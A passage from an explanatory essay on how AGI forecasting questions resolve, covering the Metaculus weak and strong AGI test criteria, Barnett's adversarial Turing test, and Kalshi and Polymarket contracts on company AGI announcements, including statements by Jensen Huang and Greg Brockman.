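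Better-informed judges might not do much better. The 284 participants in Jones and Bergen's study each played eight rounds. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) notes that their accuracy had no consistent relationship with how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. But people who use a chatbot every day have not necessarily practised detecting one, and Loebner judges in 2026 could prepare by studying the habits of particular models.

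Another complaint is that an ordinary chatbot is easy to identify because it refuses some requests. If a judge asks both sides to write a crude insult or describe their worst hangover, a person might do so without thinking, but a commercial assistant may decline or say that it is an AI. A chatbot may also know too much. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, pointed out that a person would probably not know the population of Norway, so a correct answer looks suspicious.

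Traders on another AGI market that depends on a Turing test have complained that companies' rules about what their models can say could delay a positive result by years. Even if the leading models were capable enough, traders would have to wait for someone to build one with fewer restrictions. The results for GPT-4.5 suggest that a good prompt removes much of the problem, but a company's rules may still limit what its model will say. A judge resolving the question has to decide whether the condition applies to the product the company sells or to the best version someone could make from it. The question requires a system that can pass, so a version with a special prompt should count, as long as someone builds and tests it.

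A current leading model with a suitable prompt would probably win silver in most contests. No one appears to have tested one in the old format, with expert judges and 25-minute rounds.

### The 24 rooms

Montezuma's Revenge has the weakest evidence of the four. The player explores a pyramid of rooms under a temple, collecting keys, opening doors and avoiding traps. Programs have been able to finish the first level for years, but *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) includes a map showing that a player can finish it by visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms. Researchers usually report high scores and completed levels, which don't show whether a program has met the condition of visiting all 24.

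The time limit is also strict by the standards of this research. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), Go-Explore, a well-known method that saves promising positions and returns to them later, took 57.6 million frames to solve the first level. That is about 267 hours, or 2.7 times the limit.

Go-Explore also had help that the condition seems to rule out. In that experiment, its designers gave it knowledge about the game, such as which room the player was in and which keys the player held. The new method in *TopoExplore* reads the same facts from the console's memory. To qualify under the question, a system has to work these facts out from the picture. Go-Explore also returned to saved positions, which the game's standard controls don't allow.

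A general-purpose model might do much better. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra explored unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person needed. But Montezuma's Revenge requires precise timing, because a player who jumps a moment too late falls or hits an enemy. A large model may take several seconds to choose a move, so the tester would probably have to pause the game while the model thinks. The phrase "equivalent of less than 100 hours" suggests that pausing is allowed, since it appears to refer to game time rather than real time.

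Players have been publishing maps and walkthroughs of the game since it came out in 1984, and a large model has probably read some of them. If "learn" means learning from the screen alone, no model trained on the public internet can fully satisfy the condition, and developers can't easily remove what a model has read. A more generous interpretation counts only the hours of play, since people who have read a guide to a game still have to learn to play it. This interpretation is better because the condition sets no limit on reading about the game.

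The cost should not keep developers from running this test. Researchers usually let a program choose one action every four frames, which makes 5.4 million choices in 100 hours. At one cent per choice, the full 100 hours would cost $54,000. A capable model might need only an hour, which would cost about $540. Even so, no developer appears to have published a run in which a general-purpose model visits all 24 rooms within the limit.

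### Whether the question should already have resolved

In February 2026 Mollick said that AI had met three of the four conditions. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. He returned to the list in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) again gives the Atari game as the suggested remaining item.

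Even if all three claims are right, they concern three different models, and the question requires one system. Newer models can generally do what older ones could, so a single model of late 2026 could probably pass all three of these tests. But that is an inference, and the question requires a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developer.

Some people in online discussions suspect that existing systems already meet conditions that Metaculus has not recognised as met. They think the administrators might now apply the Turing test less strictly, because the administrators' comment about well-informed judges is several years old. A good argument for this side is that the list was a stand-in for general ability, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than its author could have had in mind. A system that can prove new theorems should not fail because nobody has connected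 it to a video game.

The argument against waiving the Atari test is that the written criteria, which administrators normally follow, require all 24 rooms. A waiver would also take points from forecasters who read the question correctly and predicted a late date because the test was obscure. On the public evidence, the question should still be open in December 2026. The Turing condition is debatable and the SAT condition may be impossible to verify, but the missing Atari result alone is enough to keep the question open.

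The requirement for a unified system could also rule out a general model and admit a narrowly trained one. Suppose a model writes a small program to play Montezuma's Revenge, trains it for 50 hours and reports on its progress. The small program is a specialist of the kind the author wanted to exclude, but the general model built it without human help, which is arguably better evidence of general ability than playing the game itself. A developer could also train one model specifically on Winograd problems, SAT mathematics and this one game. That model would satisfy the requirement because all the abilities would be in the same network, even though the extra training might not have made it better at anything else.

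### How Metaculus rules on a disputed question

Under the March 2023 text, the question's author and two AI experts settle disputes by majority vote. The author chooses both experts in good faith, which gives the author a great deal of influence.

The vote also conflicts with Metaculus' current rules. The *question writing* guidelines say questions "should not give resolution authority to question authors" or other members of the community. The *Question Approval Checklist* says a resolution should almost always come from a third party's publication or the administrators' discretion. If the vote is still part of the question, administrators would have to decide whether to honour a clause that they would reject in a new question.

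Metaculus makes one exception, for questions that may be among the most important 1 percent on the platform. For these it can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to choose the resolution that best fits the criteria. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may find a replacement. A vote by the author and two experts resembles such a council, although Metaculus would normally name the council's members in the criteria.

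In other cases, the administrators apply several rules that bear on this question:

- They could accept a new contest in the Loebner format, by analogy with the rule on replacing defunct sources.
- They may clarify an open question, but they consider whether the change would be unfair to people who have already made forecasts. A clarification is most appropriate soon after a question opens, or when it adds detail without changing the meaning much.
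- They can correct a resolution that turns out to have been wrong given the information available at the time.
- After a question has closed, they require stronger evidence from anyone who complains about wording that nobody challenged while it was open.

The comment about well-informed judges fits the rule on clarifications fairly well, because it filled in a detail the question had left vague. Removing the limit on SAT exams would be a larger change. A forecaster in 2022 might reasonably have chosen a very late date, expecting that no company would reveal its training data. Dropping the limit would make that forecast worse even though nothing in the world had changed. But keeping the limit could leave the question open long after everyone agreed that AI could do the mathematics. Metaculus could also annul the question, but then years of forecasts would go unscored.

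Suppose a developer announces in 2027 that its model has passed all four tests. A sceptic might object that the Turing judges were students and that the model had read hundreds of SAT exams. The administrators, or the three voters, would have to decide which version of the SAT condition applies, and then whether students are reasonably well-informed judges. The developer's word could be enough if it is confident and credible, but the developer has a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to ask for transcripts and recordings.

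### When nobody runs the test

The list's most serious weakness is that no one has much reason to complete it. Some researchers are still interested in Turing tests and Atari games, but they study the two separately. A company that wants to impress customers will choose a newer and harder benchmark than Winogrande, and it may prefer not to advertise how well its model can pretend to be human. The Loebner Prize once paid people to attempt a Turing test, but no similar prize exists for completing all four tests together.

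The resolution date therefore depends on both when a system could pass and how long it then takes for someone to show it. If a model is already capable, and the chance that someone runs the missing tests is 20 percent a year, the median wait is about three years. If the chance is 50 percent, the median wait is one year. Two forecasters who agree about AI's abilities could therefore enter dates two years apart because they disagree about how likely someone is to run the tests.

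The rule for choosing the date adds more uncertainty. The question resolves to the first day on which the system "and its capabilities" are publicly described, even if the judgement comes later. A hobbyist might test a 2026 model in 2029 and find that it passes everything. The answer would then be 2026 if the company's original announcement described the model's capabilities well enough, but 2029 if the description has to include the four results.

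A sponsor could remove most of the delay by offering a prize for the complete set. A question writer can also reduce the delay in advance by accepting a harder test in place of an easier one, so that excellent results in university mathematics would satisfy the SAT condition. Newly written problems could replace the limit on training data. The Atari condition is harder to replace, because another game might be easier to explore or require less precise timing. Paying someone to run the Atari test would probably be simplest.

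## Adding harder tests: Metaculus on general AI

Metaculus also has a strong AGI question, which asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. One unified system must again pass four tests, but these are harder and one requires a robot. About 1,800 people had made forecasts on the question by March 2026.

### The four conditions

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the question from that month, and Manifold, a prediction market site that uses play money, has an older copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must be able to:

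1. Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The system gets a suitable robot body and instructions that a person could read, and has to work autonomously.
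3. Average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra.
4. Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with one attempt at each.

The question describes these tests as "all completable by at least some humans". That is true of each test separately, but very few people could average 90 percent across 57 subjects, let alone pass the other tests as well. Passing them all would probably take a team of people, whereas the weak AGI question's stated standard was a typical college-educated person.

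"Unified" has nearly the same meaning as in the weak AGI question, and the strong one can resolve in much the same ways.

### The written tests and the conversation

AI met the knowledge condition years ago. OpenAI reported 86.4 percent on MMLU for GPT-4 in 2023 and 92.3 percent for o1 in 2024.

The older wording also required at least 75 percent in every subject, which the copy from March 2026 omits. This requirement was harder to meet than it looked because some of the official answers are wrong. Gema and colleagues' *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology perfectly might still have scored below 75 percent. That was a good reason to drop the requirement, though it may not have been Metaculus's reason. Manifold still displays the old text on a market described as following "the same criteria" as Metaculus,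 so its traders could be reading a rule that no longer applies.

The programming condition should also be easy for the models of late 2026, which can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. APPS counts a solution only if the program passes every check supplied with the problem. The condition is also harder to meet because it allows only one attempt per problem. A system with an even chance of solving each problem would score 50 percent with one attempt, but about 97 percent if it could make five independent attempts and submit the best. Someone may have to run APPS specially, but that needs only a computer.

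The Turing test is less certain. AI systems have done well in five-minute conversations, but nobody appears to have published a two-hour test with expert judges, images and audio. Judges would have new ways to catch a machine, such as humming a tune and asking for the next line. The question also doesn't specify how many judges the system must fool. It requires a system that passes "reliably" but accepts a single demonstration if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed, so a mediocre system could qualify with one lucky result.

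### The model car

The assembly condition is the furthest from being met. The 1:8 model Ferrari is more than half a metre long, with many small parts to hold in position and fasten. Robots still struggle with much simpler jobs. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had begun to master.

The closest published test of a general AI system is probably *JARVIS* (2026), in which nine AI models controlled a simulated robot arm to follow LEGO picture manuals. Each model looked at the manual and the table, wrote a program that called ready-made skills such as grasping and placing, and then checked the result. It had to add between 1 and 29 bricks to a partly built structure. The score, out of 100, combined how many bricks the model placed and how accurately it placed them, minus a penalty for slowness.

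The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1, scored 17.39 overall. Three of the models had these average scores, depending on the size of the job:

| Bricks already in place | 1–2 bricks to add | 3–5 to add | 6 or more to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 40 | 18 | no tasks |
| 30–78 | 30 | 17 | 11 |
| 79 or more | 17 | 13 | 4 |

These scores are low even though the marking was generous. The completion part of the score counted a brick as placed if it was within 5 centimetres of its target, which is too loose for building a model car. However, most of the nine models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do. Much of the difficulty also came from planning, before the arm moved. When the models had to plan from the manual, the best identified only 25 percent of the required steps, and newer models are probably much better at this.

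Long jobs are hard because mistakes accumulate. *BrickCraft* (2026) measures this with a cumulative success rate, the share of attempts that reach each step without a failure, using a real robot arm and large Duplo bricks of two shapes. Suppose a car kit takes 300 steps and the robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If it can notice and repair nine mistakes out of ten, the failure rate per step drops to 0.1 percent and the chance of finishing rises to about 74 percent. The models in *JARVIS*, however, were bad at recovery. In 25 tasks where the researchers disturbed the assembly, attempts at recovery raised the average score from 54.73 to only 55.14.

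Results are better for robots that can practise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* describes a project in which eight AI coding agents experimented with a fleet of real robots. The robots learned to slot a graphics card into a computer, sort metal pins and cut zip ties. These tasks demand more precision than stacking bricks, but each is short, and assembling a kit requires a long series of different ones. The Metaculus question sets no limit on practice, so a developer could let robots practise on hundreds of Ferrari kits before the demonstration.

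A judge must also decide what "satisfactorily" means, including whether one crooked mirror is acceptable. *WorkBenchMark* (2026), another Duplo benchmark, shows how a question writer could be more specific. The robot must fit in a space of 1 by 1 by 2 metres, and it succeeds only if every required brick is attached in its target position. A specialised assembly robot might meet such a standard first, but it wouldn't count for the strong AGI question unless the same system could also pass the other three tests.

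### The last test sets the date

A question that requires every test resolves on the date the last one is passed. If a system passes the knowledge test in 2024, the programming test in 2025 and the Turing test in 2027, but no AI can build the car until 2034, the answer is 2034.

Requiring all four tests can make the combined forecast later than the forecast for any single test. Suppose each test has an 80 percent chance of being passed by 2030. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four are passed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. If all four depend on the same breakthrough, so that either all are passed by then or none are, the chance is 80 percent. It could be as low as 20 percent if whatever would delay one test past 2030 never delays another.

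Someone also has to run the decisive test, though a credible statement from the developer could take the place of a demonstration. If there is a 70 percent chance of either by 2030, given a system that could pass, then 41 percent falls to 29 percent and 80 percent falls to 56 percent.

The four tests are partly dependent. Better language models help with knowledge, programming and conversation at once, while assembling the car also depends on hands, cameras and practice. If the first three tests are either all passed or all failed, with an 80 percent chance of passing, and the car has an independent 80 percent chance, the joint chance is 64 percent, or 45 percent after allowing for the missing demonstration.

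The tests are also no longer equally likely to be passed. As an invented example, the chances might be 99 percent for knowledge, 98 for programming, 95 for conversation and 50 for the car. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 46 percent, close to the chance for the car alone. A forecast on the strong AGI question would therefore depend mostly on expected progress in robotics. Readers can't see this from the joint figure, so it would help if forecasters also gave a probability for each test.

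The same arithmetic makes the median for the whole question later than the median for each test. If four independent tests each have an even chance of being passed by 2032, the chance that all four are passed by then is only 6 percent. The question's median is the year by which each test has an 84 percent chance of being passed. Someone who reads it as the year when AI will probably be good at programming is likely to be wrong by several years.

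### Too strict about bodies

A robotics requirement makes sense if AGI should be able to do the work of a nurse, a plumber or a factory worker. Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. both leave physical tasks out of their definitions. A government that wants to know when machines could run a power station without people needs a forecast that includes physical tasks.

The drawback is that the question may stay open long after AI has changed the economy. Suppose in 2029 AI can do every office job more cheaply than people, but no robot can build the Ferrari until 2036. For seven years, the official answer would be that no general AI system exists. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts, calls the definition overly stringent for this reason.

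How long the delay lasts depends on what is holding robots back. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* leans towards thinking that the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was for self-driving cars. In that case, physical skill might follow soon after AI masters office work, because better models would control existing robots better. Another possibility discussed there is that the robots' bodies are inadequate, with clumsy thumbs and too little sense of touch. The question allows "appropriate actuators", so a developer may use the best hands available, but if those aren't good enough, somebody still has to invent and build better ones. Very capable AI could help with that, although building factories and running physical trials takes time.

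A separate question about robots would serve both kinds of reader better. A government planning power stations could use the later of the two dates, and a government worried about office jobs could ignore that date.

### Too weak about learning

80,000 Hours also makes the opposite complaint, that a system could satisfy the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The criteria don't require a system to pursue a goal over a long period or have original scientific insights. The objection about long projects still applies, but the mathematical results of 2026 have weakened the one about science, and a clause requiring original mathematics would probably not delay the question's resolution.

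Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* addresses a related worry, that a rigid model that can't create new abilities for itself might still pass all four tests. It resolves YES if the market's creator would find it absurd to call the system that resolves the Metaculus question an AGI. As a rough guide, the creator asks whether any fundamental limitation would stop the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. The market's probability was 76 percent, but very few people had traded, and the outcome depends mainly on the creator's judgement.

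The tests can detect some failures to learn. A judge in the two-hour conversation could invent a card game, teach it to both participants and play a few rounds, which would expose a system that couldn't learn at all. But a system with GPT-5's weakness in long-term memory could learn the game during the conversation and still pass, even if it forgot the game by the next day. That weakness would matter in a job, because an employee who had it would need the same training again every day.

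Building the car is the criteria's best protection against this because it is the only one of the four tasks that requires a long series of dependent steps. Removing the robot condition to answer the first complaint would therefore make the second one worse. A question writer could instead replace the condition with a long computer project, such as running a small online shop for three months under rules that change every few weeks. This would test memory and persistence without waiting for better robot hands.

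### Barnett's single test

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the strong AGI question, came to regard it as out of date and proposed a different one. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) drops the car, the knowledge test and the programming test, and defines the remaining test much more carefully:

- "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. This is the same length as in the older question.
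- "Informed" means that all the judges and all the human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
- "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the human participants do their best to show that they are human.
- The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 percent of the human participants.

The last rule sets a pass mark, which the older question lacks, but that mark is lenient. With five human participants, the AI passes if half the expert judges name a human as their best guess for the machine. If five of ten judges correctly identify the AI, it still passes, even though that is three times the rate expected from random guessing among the six participants.

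The test's difficulty depends on the number of human participants, which the organisers choose. Against five people, a perfect imitation would deceive each judge 83 percent of the time and pass 99.8 percent of tests with ten independent judges. If there were only one human participant, the AI would deceive a judge only by being rated above that person. A perfect imitation would then deceive each judge 50 percent of the time and fail more than a third of ten-judge tests. Requiring a minimum number of human participants would have fixed this.

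Barnett's question does solve the problem of joint conditions, since there is only one test. It also removes the wait for robots and lets Metaculus's administrators reject tests that involved cheating or conflicts of interest. The test is affordable. If ten judges and five human participants each charged $1,000 for a day, their fees would total $15,000.

Someone must still choose to run this test, but it is more likely to be run than the four-part one. A wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor depends on a similar Turing test by 2029, and other forecasters have borrowed the idea. Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, defined AGI by an adversarial test against a person in the top 5 percent who can consult experts. Manifold's *AGI When?* refers traders to Barnett's criteria but resolves to the year in which a capable system exists,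 while Barnett's question resolves only once there is a credible document about a test. If a company built such a system in 2027 and tested it in 2029, the two questions would resolve to different years.

The larger problem is that an AI can fail a Turing test for reasons that don't matter to its users. Expert judges might identify a system that does the work of a whole accounting department by a turn of phrase or a habit of agreeing too quickly. The judges must understand the AI of their time, so they will learn new ways to detect each generation of models. Dropping the robot requirement removes one reason the question might resolve after AI becomes economically important, but the expert judges may add another.

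The new test also doesn't require an AI to remember anything for longer than a conversation. The question leaves the format open, so an organiser could apparently add a second session a week later in which the judges ask about the first. But the pass rule doesn't require this, so a developer looking for the quickest success would leave it out.

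## Letting a company's announcement decide

An announcement market pays out if a company says it has achieved AGI, whatever the company's systems can do. No one has to run any tests first, whereas someone has to run the tests on Metaculus's lists before either of its questions can resolve. Kalshi has one announcement contract on OpenAI and another on any company, and Polymarket has one on whether OpenAI will make the announcement before 2027.

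The main argument for these markets is that a statement is usually easier to verify than an ability. An extreme example is Polymarket's May 2026 contract on whether Nvidia would say "AGI" during its next earnings call. According to Orrery's *Will NVIDIA say "AGI" during their next earnings call?* (2026), the audio of the call would decide the result, and the price on 21 May was 23 percent. Anyone with the recording could settle that contract in an hour or two, while a serious Turing test takes far longer to set up. But a company can say "AGI" without claiming to have built it, so a contract on achieving AGI needs more rules.

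### Three sets of rules

The wallet app Solflare reproduces the terms of both Kalshi contracts in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gives Polymarket's terms.

| | Kalshi on OpenAI | Kalshi on any company | Polymarket on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must announce | That it has attained AGI | That it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | That it has created an AGI |
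| Who must announce it | OpenAI | The company itself, "officially" | OpenAI or "an official representative" |
| Excluded phrases | None listed | "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI", "toward AGI" | None listed |
| Evidence | OpenAI | The company, US securities filings and 19 news organisations | OpenAI, and also "a consensus of credible reporting" |
| Latest deadline | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2026 |

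None of the three defines AGI, so a false announcement pays as much as a true one.

Kalshi's rule on OpenAI is a single sentence. It leaves unclear whether an executive's remark in an interview counts as an announcement by OpenAI, or whether describing a system as "AGI-level" is enough. The deadline is also ambiguous. The contract pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and the date could apply to the announcement or the achievement. If OpenAI announced in February 2030 that it had attained AGI in autumn 2029, traders could argue for either result.

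The any-company rule is worded much more carefully, but it also has a gap. It covers both public and private companies, but seems to require coverage by at least two major business news sources only for the private ones. Traders who buy "Yes" are therefore betting that at least one of thousands of companies will claim AGI. A tiny listed firm with a chatbot could do so in a press release to lift its share price, and Kalshi would apparently have to pay.

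### Prices, and the money behind them

The prices below are percentages. The 28 March prices come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), and the rest come from Solflare and ClearMarket.

| Announcement before the start of | Any company, Kalshi, 28 March 2026 | Any company, Kalshi, 8 June 2026 | OpenAI, Kalshi, 3 April 2026 | OpenAI, Polymarket, 3 June 2026 |
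|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | – | 15 | 12 |
| 2028 | – | – | 26 | – |
| 2029 | 56 | 64 | – | – |
| 2030 | 57 | 71 | 44 | – |
| 2031 | 62 | 73 | – | – |

The two prices for OpenAI before 2027 are close, although they come from different exchanges and are two months apart. In early spring, the any-company contract for before 2030 cost 13 points more than the OpenAI contract. If an announcement by OpenAI would settle both, those 13 points are the chance that some other company makes the claim before 2030 and OpenAI doesn't.

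These figures are rough because some of the markets are very small. On 28 March, Kalshi's any-company contract implied a 51 percent chance of an announcement before April 2028 and a 48 percent chance of one before July 2028. These can't both be right, since any announcement before April is also before July. A trader could in principle have bought "Yes" on July for 48 cents and "No" on April for 49 cents, paying 97 cents for a pair that returns at least a dollar whatever happens. In a busy market, someone would quickly make that trade. An error like this can last if few people are trading, if fees cancel the profit, or if one of the displayed prices comes from an old trade that nobody would repeat.

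A price of 12 percent on Polymarket's AGI contract may reflect the opinions of only a handful of people, because little money has been traded on it. The total volume by 3 June was about $78,000. A copy of the exchange's page, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, gives the launch date as 28 October 2025, so the average was about $360 a day. Volume also overstates the money at risk, because it counts every trade and the same few thousand dollars can change hands many times. By comparison, Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million.

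### Huang's three statements

On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI." This should not affect either OpenAI contract, because Huang does not speak for OpenAI. The any-company contract is harder to judge, because Nvidia is a listed company and Huang used one of the four verbs on Kalshi's list. Fridman's billion-dollar-company definition of AGI was weak, but the rule accepts any definition.

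The rule requires a statement that the company has achieved AGI, but by "we" Huang could have meant Nvidia or the whole industry. The rest of the interview suggests he meant the industry. Kahn reports that Huang was talking about OpenClaw agents, which can run on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he put the odds of 100,000 of them building Nvidia at "zero percent". A chief executive thinking aloud on a podcast is also probably not "officially" announcing anything. In addition, an announcement counts only if it comes after Kalshi issued the contract. The contract was trading by 28 March, within days of the podcast, but Kalshi may have issued it before or after Huang spoke.

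Huang made the second statement in a much more official setting, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), on 26 August. The analyst Ben Reitzes asked how self-improving AI and AGI would affect demand for chips, and mentioned that OpenAI had said it could reach AGI by the end of the year. Huang answered that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and then called such milestones "kind of senseless".

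An earnings call is about as official as a spoken statement gets, and anyone can read the transcript. But the claim is weaker than the one in March. "We could say" is not a direct assertion, and "for many tasks" drops the generality that distinguishes AGI from other AI. "We" again seems to mean the industry, since Huang had just said "we're kind of recursive at this point" about AI agents everywhere. Kalshi should not count this remark under the any-company rule. Polymarket's May contract on the word "AGI" would have paid out if it had been run again for this call.

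On Sunday 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the post passed 10 million views by Monday morning. It is the easiest of the three to reject, even though it has no qualifiers such as "I think" or "for many tasks". Kalshi's rule requires a company to announce that "it has achieved" AGI. Huang was congratulating OpenAI on its model, not claiming that Nvidia had built an AGI, and a supplier's praise isn't an announcement by OpenAI.

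News organisations disagree on how often Huang has declared AGI. Fortune's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier declarations. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* calls the September post the second of the year, although the article also describes the August remark. A judge would have to decide whether "for many tasks" makes a statement too weak to count.

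### What the markets did

Between 28 March and 8 June, the any-company prices rose by 8 points for the period before 2029, 14 points for 2030 and 11 points for 2031. Other AI news in those ten weeks could easily explain the rise, which was not an immediate reaction to the podcast because the podcast had come out before 28 March. The contract was still trading at 73 cents in June, so Kalshi had not accepted the March remark as a "Yes" and settled it. There appears to be no public record that Kalshi has since resolved the contract or that a trader has formally disputed it.

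According to one account, Polymarket's price for OpenAI rose to about 30 percent after the March remark, but no dated price seems to confirm this. A brief jump is possible, since a single trader with a few thousand dollars could move such a small market. Any rise had reversed by 3 June, when the price was 12 percent. The figure may instead come from confusing Polymarket with Kalshi, where the price for an announcement by OpenAI before 2028, a deadline one year later, was 26 percent in early April.

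A trader could sensibly have bought after the podcast, because OpenAI's executives may become more willing to say "AGI" if the head of the most important chipmaker can say it without embarrassment. That would justify a small rise in the contract's price. It would be a mistake to buy because the remark itself might settle the contract.

Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell after Huang's remarks, by 0.3 percent after the podcast and by 2 percent on the first trading day after the September post. On that day CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the market was responding to Astra, which had put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year behind. Investors seem to have cared more about the model than about what Huang called it.

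### OpenAI's own president

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to settling a contract than Huang did. At a press briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September, which he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's report, as related in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

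Brockman is an official representative of OpenAI, so he meets Polymarket's rule on who may speak. The remaining question is whether he announced that OpenAI had created an AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, argues that he did not, because declaring an era is a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without having the features of today's phones, and Astra might likewise begin an AGI era without being an AGI.

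That reading fits Brockman's words at the briefing, where he passed up a direct invitation to make the claim formal. His other remark that month, "I do think we're there", is harder to read that way. A strict judge could still answer "No" on Kalshi's any-company contract, because the rule requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. The only guidance in Kalshi's one-sentence rule on OpenAI is the verb "attained", and being "there" arguably counts as having attained AGI.

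Polymarket's second source, a consensus of credible reporting, doesn't help much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treated the remarks as a claim that AGI was here. Siegler answered "yes-ish", and Bauschard said OpenAI had made no official declaration. "No" is the better resolution under all three rules, mainly because Brockman declined to say "yes" when someone asked him directly, but a trader holding "Yes" would still have some case.

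### Who decides an unclear case

Kalshi, a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, settles its own contracts. Its staff compare the listed sources with the contract's terms, and traders can object but have no vote. Metaculus has a similar procedure, but on Kalshi traders lose money rather than points if the staff make a mistake.

Polymarket leaves the decision to a system called UMA's Optimistic Oracle. It is "optimistic" because a proposed answer stands unless someone objects. The usual procedure has four steps:

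1. An approved proposer submits an answer, such as "Yes", and puts down a deposit.
2. Anyone who disagrees has a short time, typically about two hours, to put down a matching deposit and dispute the answer.
3. After a first dispute, a proposer normally submits a new answer. If someone disputes that one as well, it goes to a vote among people who hold UMA's digital token, and those with more tokens have more votes.
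4. The winning side gets its deposit back with part of the loser's. Token holders who voted with the majority earn a reward, and those who voted with the minority lose a little.

The reward is meant to make people vote honestly. If everyone expects the others to vote for the correct answer, voting for it pays best. In an unclear case, however, voters earn the most by guessing how others will vote, which may have little to do with a careful reading of the rules. A token holder can also have money in the market they are judging.

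This has caused trouble even over the word "suit". In 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one. He appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers that several news organisations called a suit, but the token holders decided on "No". AGI could be harder to judge, because people know far less about it than about suits and can't check for it in a photograph.

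ClearMarket, which grades how clearly markets explain their resolution, gives Polymarket's AGI contract a C because the rules refer to several sources without explaining what happens if they conflict. After Brockman's briefing, one token holder could have relied on OpenAI's refusal to make a formal declaration and another on the headlines. Kalshi's any-company rule uses a closed list of sources, but the 19 news organisations on it can also disagree.

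A question writer could avoid most of these problems with a narrower rule. It could require a written statement on the company's website or in a securities filing, which would exclude podcasts, briefings and posts on X. It could require the statement to name the system that is an AGI, so that "we" has to mean the company. It could also exclude claims limited to some tasks and set a minimum company size. None of Huang's three statements would come close to meeting such a rule, and neither would Brockman's. But a company might never publish the required statement, even if its executives spent years telling journalists that they had AGI.

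### What the price measures

The price of an announcement contract depends on two things that a reader can't separate: how capable AI will be, and how willing a company is to use the word. Suppose two traders both think OpenAI has a 12 percent chance of announcing AGI by the deadline:

| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that OpenAI has AGI by then | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of an announcement if it does | 75% | 16% |
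| Chance of an announcement if it doesn't | 5% | 6% |
| Chance of an announcement | 12% | 12% |

Two traders can agree on the price of a contract that pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, yet disagree about whether AGI is likely. One thinks AGI is unlikely but that OpenAI would probably announce it, while the other thinks AGI is likely but expects OpenAI to keep quiet about it. A government preparing for AGI would want to know which of them is right, and it can't learn that from the price.

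Using the word AGI helps a company attract customers, investors and staff, and Siegler argues that it has become a marketing term with no downside for OpenAI. Nvidia gains in two ways, because it sells chips to AI companies and owns shares in some of them. In his September post, Huang mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming. On the August call, he said his only regret about investing in AI companies was not investing more and sooner. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and Huang clearly does. His statements are therefore weak evidence about what Astra can do, though he may still be right.

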